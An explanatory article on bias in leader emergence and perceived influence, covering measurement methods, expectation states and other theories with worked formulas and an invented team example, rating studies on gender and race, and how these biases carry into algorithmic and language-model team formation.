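# Bias in leader emergence and perceived influence, and its implications for AI-mediated team formation

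## What leader emergence, perceived influence and automated team formation are

Leader emergence is the process by which group members come to see someone as a leader without a formal appointment. It happens, for example, in student project groups, on committees and in volunteer software projects. Psychologists and sociologists have studied it since at least the 1930s, often by giving a small "leaderless group" a task and watching who takes over.

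Much of the research concerns bias. Team members may follow someone because of that person's gender, race or early good luck rather than their contribution to the work. This concern now extends to the programs that universities, companies and online platforms use to sort people into teams or suggest teammates. Researchers have also begun to test language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) for this task. Many of these programs use records of people's past work and what others thought of them, so a biased human judgement in one team can affect who is chosen for the next.

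### Emergence, appointment and leading well

A formal leader holds a position that people outside the group recognise, according to *13.3 Leader Emergence*, a section of an OpenStax management textbook. An emergent leader has only the recognition of the other members. A person can have the position, the recognition or both. In *Communication style drives emergent leadership attribution in virtual teams*, Rennie, Prieur and Platt (2023) recorded the two separately for sixteen members of a student medical club. They measured formal leadership by each member's rank in the club, from 1 for an entry-level first-year student to 9 for the president. To measure emergent leadership, they put the members into groups of four for a decision task and asked everyone afterwards who had led.

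Emergence is a matter of degree, and a group need not end up with exactly one leader. *The Emergence of Individual and Collective Leadership in Task Groups* (Paunova, 2015), a review of the field, describes it as a pattern of perceived influence and deference among all the members. The pattern can be centralised, with one person far ahead, or distributed, with everyone at a similar level. It can also be dense or sparse, depending on how much leadership the members see in the group overall, so a group in which everyone scores equally may consist entirely of leaders or have none.

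Emerging as a leader is also different from leading well. Lei, Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Do Chameleons Lead Better?*, define leadership effectiveness as a leader's performance in guiding a unit towards its goals, and they note that the people who judge emergence typically know little about that performance. In principle, effectiveness is tested by what the group achieves, but researchers usually ask the leader's supervisor, peers or subordinates for a rating. This makes bias harder to study, because a rater who pictures leaders as men may mark a woman down on both emergence and effectiveness, and the two scores will then agree because of the rater's bias.

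Asking separate questions about leader emergence and effectiveness helps, but only to a degree. In *Differential Behavioral Pathways Linking Personality to Leadership Emergence and Effectiveness in Groups*, Härtel, Hoch and Back (2024) had 364 people take turns leading brief online tasks and rate one another on both. Because participants led in assigned turns, the emergence score measures how leader-like each person appeared, not who would have taken charge without being told to.

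Perceived influence is how much others believe a person shapes a group's decisions. It overlaps with leader emergence but is not the same, since members may think a quiet adviser settled every question and still not call that adviser their leader. It can also differ from the person's actual influence on those decisions.

### How researchers measure them

The simplest measure is a nomination. After the task, each member names the person who led. Rennie and colleagues scored each person by dividing the number of times others chose them by the number of times others could have chosen them. Each participant met three others in each of four sessions, so someone chosen six times out of a possible twelve would score 0.5. A vote is similar, but it gives someone the role, and often only people who have agreed to stand can receive one.

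Ratings give more detail than nominations. Members or outside observers score each person on a questionnaire such as the General Leadership Impression scale, which Lei and colleagues list among the standard instruments. In a round-robin design, every member rates every other member. *It's Not Just What Is Said, but When It's Said* (Gerpott, Lehmann-Willenbrock and colleagues, 2019) used this design with 42 self-managed teams. A rater can score two people high, or nobody, whereas a single nomination always produces a leader, even in a group that had none.

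Researchers can also treat each naming as an arrow from one person to another and count the arrows each person receives. *Leadership as an emergent group process* used this method with 41 students on a three-month programme abroad, three times over the life of the group. A common workplace version asks people whom they go to for advice or whom they work with. Those counts measure leadership less directly, since a person may have many contacts because they have worked in the same office for twenty years.

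Paunova notes that a few researchers have used a person's rate of participation as the measure of leader emergence. *Testing the Babble Hypothesis* (MacLaren, Yammarino and colleagues, 2020) found that speaking time does predict who emerges as a leader. But researchers who define leadership as talking cannot test whether listeners respond equally to people who talk the same amount.

Actual influence is harder to measure, because it requires knowing what people thought before the discussion. *Action-based confidence sharing and collective decision making* collected a private answer from each participant and then had the group settle on a joint one. It scored a participant's influence as 1 if their private answer became the group's decision and 0 if it did not. This rule is clear and easy to apply, but it also gives a 1 to someone who happened to agree with the majority and never spoke.

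### One team in numbers

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Ana, Ben, Carla, David and Ema take a ten-question quiz. Each writes down private answers, then they discuss the questions and hand in one team answer for each. For simplicity, suppose that on every question exactly one member's private answer matches the team's answer. The team gets seven right. Afterwards, each member names one other person as the leader and rates the influence of the other four from 1 to 7.

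| Member | Speaking share | Leader nominations | Perceived influence (mean rating) | Private answers the team adopted | Points added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 45% | 3 | 6.0 | 5 | 2 |
| Carla | 20% | 1 | 4.5 | 1 | 1 |
| David | 15% | 1 | 4.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ana | 15% | 0 | 3.0 | 3 | 3 |
| Ema | 5% | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

Ben is the emergent leader on any of the usual measures. The others are right that he had the most influence, since the team adopted five of his answers, but three of those were wrong, so his contribution lagged behind his influence. Ana contributed most to the score, and the team adopted more of her answers than Carla's or David's. Yet the others rated her influence below both of theirs, and nobody named her as leader. Her perceived influence was therefore lower than her actual influence and her contribution.

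Ema had privately written the right answer to each of the three questions the team got wrong. She knew as much that was useful to the team as Ana did, but her measured contribution is zero.

Even the last column is debatable, because it gives credit only for having the right answer, so Carla gets none for, say, keeping time and drawing out the others. To call a group's choice of leader mistaken, a researcher must first say what the choice should have been based on.

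### Four things that people call bias

Much confusion in this field comes from using one word for several problems.

The most obvious form of bias is a gap in outcomes. In the invented team, the two men received four nominations and the three women received one. The men added 1.5 points each and the women about 1.3, so contribution accounts for little of the difference in nominations. Software auditors have formal measures for such gaps, but the same gap can have several causes.

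One of them is a biased judgement of equal behaviour. Ana and David spoke for the same share of the time and Ana contributed more, but the others rated David higher. That looks like a double standard, but one team isn't enough to prove it, because David may have spoken earlier or sounded more confident. To isolate the judgement, a researcher has to keep the behaviour the same and change only who appears to be doing it.

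People can get unequal chances to contribute before anyone judges them. Perhaps the others talked over Ema, or never asked her. Paunova cites research on this mechanism, in which people who expect a social group to be good at some kind of work give its members more chances to do it. A fair listener who rated Ema on what she said would still rate her low because she said almost nothing, and a check of the ratings would find no bias.

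People also differ in how willing they are to stand for leader. Suppose the team votes on a leader for the next round, and only Ben and David put their names forward. If Ana is the best candidate, this is self-exclusion, where the best candidate does not put themselves forward strongly enough to be eligible. If Ana stands and the team elects Ben, it is peer-exclusion, where the best candidate is eligible but the group chooses someone else. An anonymous ballot might reduce peer-exclusion, but it does not help someone who does not stand.

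Willingness can also depend on how colleagues have treated someone in the past. Kellogg Insight's *When What You Know Is Not Enough* reports Phillips and Thomas-Hunt's argument that when colleagues dismiss women's expertise, the women lose confidence and begin to censor themselves. On that account, a woman's reluctance in a meeting is partly the result of earlier biased judgements, and an observer who records only that meeting will attribute it to personal choice.

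### Three kinds of tool

A team-formation tool is software that suggests, ranks or assigns people for a team. *A Taxonomy of Team-Assembly Systems* (Gómez-Zará, DeChurch and Contractor, 2020) sorts such systems by how much control users have and how many of them take part. For studying bias, the most useful distinction is who or what makes the final choice.

Some tools assign people to teams outright. An instructor enters the results of a class survey, for example, and the program returns finished teams. The designers may have fixed the criteria in advance, or the instructor may set them, as with CATME, a system for forming student teams. *Shaping Collaborations with Algorithms* (Gomez-Zara, Kam and colleagues, 2024) describes an assignment program that starts with random teams, swaps members between them and keeps the combinations that score higher for variety in age, gender, race and project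 skills. Members see their team when it is complete.

Other tools show users a ranked list of candidates to invite. Users can pick anyone on the list, but the designers have decided what counts as a good match and, in some systems, which people to leave out.

The newest approach is to ask a language model to pick the team. In *Once Upon a Team*, Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2026) put developers' profiles from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, into groups of ten. They told the model to act as a recruiter, choose exactly six people from each group and give each one a role from a fixed list of software tasks. They ran every group ten times per model to make the results more robust.

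### From past data to a team

A ranking tool goes through five steps, and a biased human judgement can enter at each.

Automated team formation begins with data about people. On My Dream Team, the platform Gomez-Zara and colleagues used, participants filled in a survey on their demographics, personality and leadership, rated their own skills on a five-point scale and named the participants they already knew or had worked with. Self-ratings bring in differences in confidence, and names of past collaborators bring in homophily, the tendency to choose people similar to oneself. Other tools use peer ratings or past roles, which carry whatever bias the peers had.

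Next comes a score. A user of My Dream Team says how much each criterion matters, from −3 to +3, and the program multiplies each weight by the candidate's value on that criterion and adds up the results:

S = Σ (weight of the criterion × candidate's value on it)

Suppose a manager is looking for a new member and considers the people in the invented quiz team. The tool has stored two values for each person: leadership, which is the share of four possible nominations they received, and skill, which is the points they added divided by three. The manager gives leadership a weight of 3 and skill a weight of 1. Ben scores 3 × 0.75 + 0.67 = 2.92. Carla and David each score 3 × 0.25 + 0.33 = 1.08. Ana, who added the most points, scores 3 × 0 + 1 = 1.00, and Ema scores 0. The formula treats everyone alike, but the nominations were biased, and the manager's choice of weights increased the effect of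 that bias.

Recommenders that learn from behaviour can introduce bias in other ways. In *Teaming in the AI Era*, Almutairi (2025) describes collaborative filtering, which suggests teammates whom similar users preferred, and warns that it can produce homogeneous teams. Such recommenders can also show popularity bias, favouring people who already appear often in their data.

The system then lists candidates in order of score. Designers can change this order afterward, which is called re-ranking. Gomez-Zara and colleagues did it by multiplying each fit score by a second score for how much the candidate would add to the team's variety. If the manager's team is all male, and the variety score is 1.5 for a woman and 1 for a man, Carla rises to about 1.6 and Ana to 1.5, which puts both ahead of David. Ana still ranks below Carla, and Ema's score is still 0, because this kind of re-ranking changes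 which candidates are visible but doesn't correct the records behind their fit scores.

Users then choose whom to invite, and their own preferences again affect the outcome. They may stop reading after the first few names. In My Dream Team they also saw each candidate's name and photograph, from which they could guess gender and race. *Teammate Invitation Networks* (2023) divides team formation into search, invitation, response and composition, and a candidate can decline an invitation. Someone the tool ranks fairly may therefore still receive no invitations, or have their own invitations declined.

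In the last step, the members work as a team, and if they have no appointed leader, leader emergence starts again. If the tool stores their ratings of one another, those ratings become data for the next search.

A tool that assigns people to teams does not have users choose from a list, so their homophily cannot affect the selection at that point. The result still depends on the data, the criteria and the judgement of whoever set them. When the tool is a language model, it is hard to see how it gets from the data to a team. Parziale and colleagues' prompt did not ask for scores or a ranking, so there are no weights to inspect, unlike in the manager's search. Human judgement can enter through the model's training text, how candidates describe themselves in a short biography, and the wording of the prompt. The model also assigns roles, which affects who gets the chance to contribute once the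 work begins.

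## Theories of why groups grant some members more influence

Several theories could explain why the invented quiz team rated David as more influential than Ana, although she added more to the score. The theories differ on what Ana's teammates were judging, and so on what would help her. Hiding names should work if they guessed her ability from her gender, but should do much less if men and women arrive with different ideas of how a team shares leadership.

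### Expectation states theory

Expectation states theory grew out of work by Robert Bales, who studied small problem-solving groups in the early 1950s. According to *Status Organizing Processes* (Berger, Rosenholtz and Zelditch, 1980), Bales found that even strangers of equal status soon became unequal. The same members tended to get more chances to speak, contribute more, receive more approval and win more disagreements. Once this ranking had formed, it was stable.

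Groups whose members differed in age, sex, race or occupation developed a ranking almost at once. The ranking matched the members' standing outside the group, and it appeared even when the difference had no established connection with the task.

The theory attributes both patterns to performance expectations, a group's often unspoken guesses about how useful each member's contributions will be. Among equals, these guesses form during the conversation. Where members differ, the guesses start from status characteristics, which are attributes such as gender or expertise that lead people to expect better or worse performance. A specific characteristic, such as reading ability, affects expectations about particular tasks. A diffuse characteristic, such as gender, also affects expectations about general competence, so it can matter in almost any task.

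A characteristic that distinguishes group members can affect their influence even if it is irrelevant to the task, because members act as if it were relevant unless someone has shown that it isn't. Berger and his co-authors call this the burden of proof, since anyone who denies the connection has to prove it. Suppose Ana and David are choosing a route for a road trip. David's opinion can carry more weight even if neither of them believes that men read maps better. If both were women, gender would have no effect unless they linked it to map-reading.

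Expectations then change what people do. Teammates turn to David for answers, so he offers more suggestions. They judge a suggestion more favorably when it comes from him, and Ana is more likely to give way when the two disagree. Sociologist Cecilia Ridgeway argues in a 2001 review that gender beliefs also affect how assertive men and women are in the first place. By the end, David may actually have contributed more, and the group can take that as proof that its expectations were right.

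The theory covers only groups that want to get a shared task right and think it proper to consider one another's views. In such groups, it predicts that a woman who holds back in a mixed team will speak up more in an all-female one, because expectations depend on how members compare with one another. This prediction distinguishes it from theories based on personality or upbringing.

### From status to a number

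The theory's founders also wanted to predict how much influence a given difference produces. In the standard experiment, two participants work through a series of ambiguous choices. Each picks an answer, learns what the partner picked and then makes a final choice. The experimenter controls how often the two appear to disagree. Researchers measure the probability that a participant keeps their first answer after a disagreement, called P(S), with S for "stay".

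The first step in the calculation is to count the links in the reasoning that connects a person to success or failure. One chain for David has four links: he is a man, men are thought more competent in general, competent people are thought good at this task, and people who are good at it succeed. Another has five links because it passes through the opposite category: David is a man, man is the opposite of woman, women are thought less competent, less competent people are thought worse at the task, and people who are worse at it fail. Both chains favour David. Ana has two corresponding chains, and both count against her.

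Shorter chains carry more weight. Walker (1999), in *A Program for Calculating P(S) in Complex, Asymmetric Status Structures*, gives the code for three published sets of weights. The one that Fisek and colleagues developed gives a chain of i links the weight

f(i) = 1 − exp(−2.618^(2 − i))

This comes to 0.632 for two links, 0.317 for three, 0.136 for four, 0.054 for five and 0.021 for six. A person's expectation score, e, is then

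e = [1 − Π(1 − f) over favourable chains] − [1 − Π(1 − f) over unfavourable chains]

where Π means that the terms are multiplied together. Multiplying has the effect that each new piece of evidence counts for less when it agrees with what people already think. Finally, the difference between two scores gives the chance that someone resists influence:

P(S) = m + q × (own score − partner's score)

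Here m is the chance that a person keeps their answer when a partner with the same score disagrees, and q sets how strongly a difference in scores changes that chance. Walker's example uses m = 0.66 and q = 0.1.

Suppose Ana and David take a new quiz as a pair and know nothing about each other's skill. David's score is 1 − (1 − 0.136)(1 − 0.054) = 0.183 and Ana's is −0.183, a gap of 0.365 when calculated from the unrounded scores. Bianchi and Walker (2026), in *Constructing Stability*, report almost the same gap figure for a man and a woman doing a mathematics assignment, but as the man's own score. With Walker's values, David keeps his answer in 69.7% of disagreements and Ana keeps hers in 62.3%.

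Now suppose both learn that Ana is good at this kind of quiz and David is not. Balkwell (1990), in *Status Characteristics & Social Interaction*, works through the chains for a skill the task requires, which have only two and three links. Ana's favourable evidence comes to 1 − (1 − 0.632)(1 − 0.317) = 0.749. The chains from gender still count against her, so her score is 0.749 − 0.183 = 0.566, and David's is −0.566. Ana now keeps her answer 77.3% of the time and David 54.7%.

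The same method covers the cases in which both are skilled or only David is.

| What the pair know | Ana's score | David's score | Ana keeps her answer | David keeps his |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender only | −0.183 | 0.183 | 62.3% | 69.7% |
| Both are skilled | 0.450 | 0.699 | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| Only Ana is skilled | 0.566 | −0.566 | 77.3% | 54.7% |
| Only David is skilled | −0.795 | 0.795 | 50.1% | 81.9% |

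Skill matters far more than gender here, but gender still has an effect. When Ana and David are equally good, the gap shrinks by about a third but does not close. This fits a 1983 experiment by Pugh and Wahrman. According to the summary in *How Attitudes Affect Gender as a Status Characteristic* (Randolph, 2019), the status difference disappeared only when the woman was better than the man at a new task.

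In the formula, gender also hurts a skilled woman more than it helps a skilled man. If both partners had the same gender, the skilled one would keep their answer 81.0% of the time. That figure is 0.9 points higher for a skilled man paired with a less skilled woman, because his gender only confirms what his skill already suggests, and 3.7 points lower for a skilled woman paired with a less skilled man, because her gender contradicts what her skill suggests.

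### How far to trust the numbers

The choice of weights matters little, since Walker's other two sets give gender gaps of about 0.39 and 0.46 instead of 0.365. The choice of q matters much more. Thye and Kalkhoff (2009), in *Seeing the Forest Through the Trees*, list estimates from 28 experiments in which m runs from 0.50 to 0.79 and q from 0.005 to 0.22. With gender alone, the difference between David's and Ana's chances of standing firm would be 0.4 percentage points at the lowest q and 16 at the highest.

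Part of this variation comes from the laboratory set-up. Thye and Kalkhoff found that q was higher when participants introduced themselves by video than in the basic experiment, and lower in one computerised version. Researchers also exclude participants who, for example, suspect the deception or do not care what their partner thinks, and studies that excluded more people reported lower values of m. The formula is therefore better at ranking situations than at predicting how often a particular colleague will give way.

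People might combine conflicting information, or they might simplify it by ignoring whatever does not fit the main pattern. Freese and Cohen reported in 1973 that people seemed to simplify. Participants who had the higher-status age and knew nothing else kept their answers 69.7% of the time. Among those who also learned that they had done worse than their partner on two other abilities, the figure was 59.1%, close to the 56.9% for people who knew only about the abilities. Participants seemed to ignore age once they knew about the abilities.

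Balkwell refitted both explanations to these data and found that either could account for them. Webster and Driskell's experiment on race distinguished between them better. Participants who did worse on two abilities kept their answers 50.8% of the time when they had no information about race, and 58.3% when race gave them the higher status. The combining formula predicts 51.4% and 57.3%. If people ignored race once it conflicted with ability, both figures should be 54.6%, a prediction that Balkwell's statistical test rejected. For a team, this means that telling people about Ana's record will help her but is unlikely to stop her gender from influencing them.

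Language models can also defer to status labels. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) labeled two copies of the same model "senior expert" and "junior trainee". The junior deferred in 59% of trials and the senior in 24%. When the two models were different, differences in capability outweighed the labels.

### Objections to expectation states theory

The theory treats status beliefs as common knowledge in a society, so it gives no role to whether a particular person holds sexist views. Randolph challenges this, arguing that people learn about gender from their parents, work and friends, and that those who learn different things may form different expectations. In an online experiment with 400 people, Randolph found a complex relationship between attitudes and expectations. The usual reply is that people who reject a stereotype may still act on it, because they know that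 others believe it or because the process is not conscious. Randolph cites a 2005 study by Rashotte and Webster in which people with egalitarian views behaved in line with the ordinary status beliefs. This is a good reason not to assume that screening team members with an attitude questionnaire removes gender bias.

*Status Characteristics and Performance Expectations: A Reformulation* (2002) argues that the theory's burden-of-proof rule is inconsistent with the idea of a general expectation of competence, and proposes a version with competing predictions.

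The beliefs may also be fading. Ridgeway says nobody can tell whether the forces that preserve gender inequality will stop its decline or only slow it, but she judges them strong enough to make progress toward equality difficult. The formula is of little help in tracking such a change because it counts links and records only who ranks higher, so a mild belief that men are more competent produces the same score as a strong one.

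New status characteristics can also form. Bianchi and Walker gave 100 undergraduate women a high or low position on an invented characteristic, and each woman then did two tasks with a partner. The characteristic affected who influenced whom on both tasks, although the size of the effect depended on which task came first. An organisation could presumably create such a characteristic by accident, for example by publishing a score for each employee. Simulation studies address how people come to favour a group because of its past advantages.

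### Role congruity theory

Expectation states theory concerns how useful people think someone will be. In *Role congruity theory of prejudice toward female leaders* (2002), Eagly and Karau instead attribute prejudice to a mismatch between what many people think women should be (warm and considerate) and what they think leaders should be (forceful). Because of this mismatch, people see women as less promising candidates for leadership and also judge leader-like behaviour less favourably when a woman does it, so a woman can lose support either for seeming too gentle to lead or for leading firmly.

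Ridgeway's version of expectation states theory also predicts a penalty for assertive women, because they violate the expected status order. The two accounts differ on what would reduce the penalty. If it comes from a mismatch with the role, changing how the team sees the role should help, even when the members and the task stay the same. Ana's chances should improve if the team is looking for someone to coach it and draw people out, and worsen if it wants someone to take charge. Expectation states theory predicts this only if the new view of the role also changes who seems competent at the task.

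The meta-analysis *Are Leader Stereotypes Masculine?* (Koenig et al., 2011) found that people on average see leaders as masculine, but less so than they used to. This stereotype was also less masculine in education than in other fields, and less so for mid-level positions than for top ones. Role congruity theory would therefore predict a smaller gender gap in a student project group than among candidates for chief executive. Koenig's earlier dissertation, *Testing and Extending Role Congruity Theory of Prejudice* (2007), also applied the theory to men and to people with a mental illness, since in principle anyone whose group does not match a role could face the same prejudice.

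One objection to the theory is that it relies on too flattering a stereotype of women. *Behind Closed Doors*, a paper in *Organization Science*, argues that there is also an "uncommunal" stereotype, on which women are sly and untrustworthy. This would explain better than a simple clash between warmth and authority why people distrust successful women and watch them more closely for wrongdoing. The paper offers the idea as an addition to existing theories. People could hold both stereotypes, but the two call for different remedies. For example, describing leadership as warm and cooperative would not help a woman whose colleagues think her warmth is an act.

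Some evidence suggests that the setting can reduce the penalty women leaders face. In an experiment reported in *Status Processes and the Institutionalization of Women as Leaders*, Lucas found that male leaders had more influence than female ones, and that leaders appointed for their ability had more influence than those picked at random. The men's advantage shrank when the experiment presented female leadership as an established practice. Lucas drew this prediction from status characteristics theory and from institutional theory, which concerns how practices come to seem normal, but role congruity theory would predict much the same.

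### Matching a picture of a leader

In Robert Lord's leader categorisation theory, one of the implicit leadership theories, people carry a mental picture of a typical leader, perhaps someone decisive, intelligent and confident. When they meet someone who matches enough of it, they classify that person as a leader, often within moments. They may then remember the person doing leader-like things that never happened. The theory applies to everyone, whatever their gender or race. It can explain gender bias, if the picture is of a man, but also why a tall man with a deep voice could have an advantage over a short one.

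Because people also infer leadership from results, the theory predicts that learning how a team did will affect how much leadership they see in its members. Suppose two audiences watch the same recording of the quiz team, and the experimenter tells one that the team won and the other that it lost. The first audience should see more leadership in Ben, although he did the same things in both cases. Teams that fill in peer ratings after getting their marks may make the same mistake.

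The theory can seem circular because it appears to explain why people call someone a leader by saying that the person resembles what they call a leader. Researchers can avoid this by asking people to describe a typical leader before they see the group, then checking whether the descriptions predict whom they choose. Another criticism is that the theory does not show whether the traits people associate with leaders help a group, and Paunova notes that work of this kind generally does not address the question. Lord argued in 1977 that useful behaviour, the perception of leadership and social influence are separate processes. On that view, the theory is only about perception, and a separate study would have to show whether the group chose well.

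### Resembling the group

According to Michael Hogg's social identity theory of leadership, people who care about belonging to a group judge each other against their idea of its typical member, rather than their idea of a leader. Their idea of the typical member emphasizes whatever sets the group apart from others. They like and trust the person who comes closest to it, and they go along with that person's suggestions. This effect should be stronger the more attached they are to the group.

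A change of rival group may therefore change who emerges as leader, even if the members, their skills and the task stay the same. Programmers who compare themselves with the sales department may follow their most technical colleague. If they compare themselves instead with a competitor known for ignoring its customers, they may turn to whoever gets on best with clients.

The theory also explains bias differently. In a mostly male team, a woman may seem less typical of the group even to people who think women are equally competent and suited to leadership. She should have more influence in a mostly female team that takes pride in being one.

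The effect of resembling the group is difficult to separate from the effect of status. Members whom everyone already respects may define what is typical, in which case resembling the group is partly a result of influence and not its cause. *The Effects of Status and Group Membership Modeled in a Graph-Theoretic Setting* (2005) combines both processes in one model by adding to the chains of the status formula a shared idea of the type of person who would be a good source of information. Its abstract presents this as a first step towards joining the theories, so it does not settle which process matters more when they conflict.

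### Claiming and granting

The theories so far mostly describe how an audience judges a candidate. DeRue and Ashford argued in 2010 that leadership requires one person to claim it, for instance by setting the agenda, and others to grant it by following along or asking for direction. Each exchange makes it easier for both sides to act the same way next time. If nobody grants the claim, the person may stop making it.

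The same act can therefore have opposite results, depending on how others respond. If Ana proposes a plan and Carla asks her what to do next, Ana is on the way to becoming a leader. If everyone ignores the plan and goes on talking, she may well say less in the next meeting, and over time she could begin to exclude herself.

The theory also allows two people to lead each other on different parts of a job, which a single ranking of members cannot show.

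One weakness is that the theory does not specify whose claims a group will grant. It has to be combined with status beliefs, role expectations or something else to predict that David's proposal will succeed where Ana's fails. Its defenders can answer that it was meant to describe the process, and that it implies researchers should record responses as well as claims. Counting only how often women put themselves forward would leave out how the group responds when they do.

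### Different ideas of how leadership is shared

Trainer (2025), in *An Investigation of Gender Differences in the Perception and Enactment of Leadership*, combines the idea that leadership is claimed and granted with research on childhood. Most explanations of the gender gap assume that people respond differently to men and women. Trainer suggests that men and women also learn different rules. Boys tend to play in larger groups with a clear hierarchy, and girls in smaller, more cooperative ones. As adults, men may therefore expect one or two people to lead, while women may expect leadership to shift among members.

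On this view, a woman who follows a colleague's lead thinks she can still lead later, but a man may take her support as a sign that she is a follower. Women would then grant leadership to others more often than others grant it to them, even if no one thought less of their ability. Hiding everyone's gender should leave much of this gap in place, because the difference lies in the beliefs people bring to the team. Status and role theories, by contrast, predict that the gap would mostly close.

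Trainer tested the idea in three studies: interviews and surveys about past teams, a network of top and middle managers, and an experiment in which people read about the same teams. Together, the studies showed that women saw more leaders and leadership relationships than men did and granted leadership more readily.

The managers' network is weak evidence against the other theories, because expectation states theory also predicts that women will defer more if they have lower status at work. The experiment is a better test, since the readers were not members of the teams they judged. But finding a difference between adult men and women does not show that childhood games caused the difference. Women may have learned to notice shared leadership at work, perhaps because they had fewer chances to hold the top position. To decide between these explanations, a study would have to follow people over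 time or compare those who grew up in different kinds of groups.

### Where the predictions differ

Most of the entries below are inferences from each theory's mechanism, not predictions its founders published. The last column is the least certain. Berger and colleagues report that status had less effect in groups whose members knew one another well. But expectations tend to confirm themselves, and in a simulation that Paunova describes, early judgements persisted after nineteen rounds in which only competence earned status.

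| Theory | Identity is hidden | Skill is shown | People work together for longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation states | The gap from the hidden trait closes, but members rank one another on other cues | The gap shrinks but remains at equal skill, and a clearly better woman comes out ahead | The early ranking tends to last, though status may matter less as people get to know one another |
| Role congruity | The gap closes unless writing or speaking style gives gender away | More people see a woman as a candidate, but she may lose approval if she seems forceful | The gap shrinks only if people change their picture of women or of the role |
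| Leader categorisation | Members choose whoever still sounds like a leader | Helps if skill is part of the picture of a leader | Good results raise the ratings of whoever already seems to lead |
| Social identity | Members follow whoever sounds most typical of the group | Helps if the group prides itself on that skill | Being typical matters more as attachment to the group grows |
| Claiming and granting | Fewer claims fail because of who made them, but reluctant people still make few | Raises both claims and grants | Roles harden if others keep granting the same person's claims |
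| Different ideas of sharing | Much of the gap remains | Little change | The gap remains unless the team agrees on how to share leadership |

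## Scenario and rating studies of who is judged to be a leader

In a working team, it is hard to tell whether people undervalue one member or whether that member behaves differently from the others. Some rating studies avoid this problem by showing everyone the same behaviour, in a written description or a recording, and changing only the name, gender or race of the person responsible. If the ratings then differ by more than chance, that change caused the difference. Other rating studies ask people to describe a typical leader.

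Studies that ask people to describe a typical leader measure the stereotypes that role congruity theory and leader categorisation theory rely on, but not whether people treat a particular person differently. A strong stereotype can exist alongside a small difference in treatment.

### How masculine the typical leader is

Koenig et al. combined the results of three methods, all of which ask about leaders in general.

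In the best-known type of rating study, one group of participants rates successful middle managers on a list of traits, usually 92. Other groups rate men in general or women in general on the same list. The researchers then measure how closely the ratings of managers match those of men and those of women, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no resemblance. Across 40 studies, the match averaged 0.62 for men and 0.25 for women.

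Another method has participants rate leaders on two scales, one of forceful traits such as assertive and competitive, the other of caring traits such as warm and compassionate. On average, leaders scored 1.55 standard deviations higher on the forceful scale, a very large gap. The true gap is probably smaller. Small studies tended to report the largest gaps, and a standard correction for this reduces the average to 1.15. Studies by the two researchers who invented the method also found a larger gap (1.68) than studies by others (1.17).

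The last method asks participants to rate occupations on a single scale from 1 (very feminine) to 7 (very masculine). Leadership jobs averaged 4.91, where 4 is neutral. Boat captain was rated among the most masculine, and head librarian fell on the feminine side in all four samples that included it.

All three methods suggest that people's idea of a leader became less masculine between the 1970s and the 2000s, but the evidence is uneven. On the trait lists, the match between women and managers rose while the match between men and managers stayed about the same. People seem to have added understanding and warmth to their idea of a leader without dropping the older traits. On the forceful and caring scales, the gap shrank by about 0.4 standard deviations per decade, but adjusting for other differences between the studies cuts that to about 0.2, just short of statistical significance. For occupations,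 the decline depends heavily on the earliest sample, from 1975, in which leadership jobs were 2.16 standard deviations on the masculine side of neutral. In the six later samples, they were between 0.60 and 0.89 on that side.

Koenig's team stopped searching for studies in 2009, so their trend ends there. Zehnter, Wolfmayr and colleagues (2025) found in *Text-mining obituaries between 1953 and 2019* that descriptions of women leaders had become more like those of men leaders, but women and men were still evaluated differently.

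Men pictured managers as more masculine than women did. On the trait lists, the match between women and managers was 0.11 when men did the rating and 0.37 when women did. A woman whose promotion depends on a panel of men may therefore face a stronger stereotype than the overall average suggests. However, most of the samples were undergraduates, who may have had little experience of managers of either sex.

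### Credit for the same behaviour

Koenig's team left out studies of specific people, but a 1992 meta-analysis by Eagly, Makhijani and Klonsky covers experiments in which participants rated leaders who differed only in gender. The overall gap in favour of men was small. It was larger when the leader behaved in a stereotypically masculine way, especially by giving orders, and when men usually held the role. Only male raters devalued women's leadership.

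The stereotype is strong but the average penalty is small, probably in part because a description of someone's behaviour gives raters other information to judge by. If so, the stereotype should matter most when the behaviour is open to interpretation, as it often is when someone speaks up in a meeting.

In *The Social Consequences of Voice* (2018), McClean, Martin, Emich and Woodruff distinguished speaking up to propose an improvement from speaking up to warn about a problem. In their first study, they surveyed teams of cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Men who proposed improvements gained more respect from their teammates than women who did so, and that respect made them more likely to emerge as leaders. Warning about problems did not have these benefits.

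The cadets' ideas may have differed in quality, so the researchers also ran an experiment in which participants listened to a sales team's meeting. One team member, called either Eric or Erica, spoke from the same script. Participants gave Eric more status and saw him as more of a leader when he proposed new ideas, but Erica got no comparable benefit from proposing the same ideas.

The two studies have different weaknesses, so their similar results make it less likely that either weakness explains the finding. The cadets knew one another and had a real task, but the researchers could not control what they said. The listeners heard identical words but had no stake in the outcome.

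"Speak up more" may therefore be poor advice for Ana if her teammates do not credit her for it. An organisation that logs suggestions would give Ana and David equal credit for equal ideas, while one that uses peer ratings of leadership might not.

### Whether people picture a White leader

In 2008, Rosette, Leonardelli and Phillips tested whether being White is part of Americans' picture of a business leader. *Americans Expect Business Leaders To Be White, And White Leaders To Succeed*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes their four experiments. In them, 943 students with work experience read invented newspaper clippings and performance reviews.

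When the text did not give a leader's race, participants tended to assume that the leader was White, even when the company's existing leaders were described as 80% African American, 80% Hispanic American or 80% Asian American. They did not assume this about people who were not leaders. Participants from racial minorities assumed a White leader as often as White participants did, so a preference for one's own group cannot explain the result. In other experiments, the text gave the leader's race, and participants who read that a leader was responsible for the organisation's success rated White leaders as more effective than minority leaders with the same record.

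Later researchers had trouble reproducing this. *Testing the generalizability of the white leadership standard in the post-Obama era* (Ubaka, Lu and Gutierrez, 2022) reports four experiments in which the preference was weaker and depended on context. *Is white always the standard?* (Obenauer and Kalsher, 2022) reports minimal support for the idea that being White is part of how people picture a leader. Across its six studies, participants did not rate White leaders more favourably than others in any condition, and non-White leaders had a marginal advantage in four of the studies.

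The association may have faded as more people from minorities have become leaders, which is the explanation Ubaka and colleagues favour. Or people may still make the association but avoid revealing it when a question mentions race. *Are Leaders Still Presumed White by Default?* (Petsko and Rosette, 2023) reports three experiments designed to find out which explanation is right.

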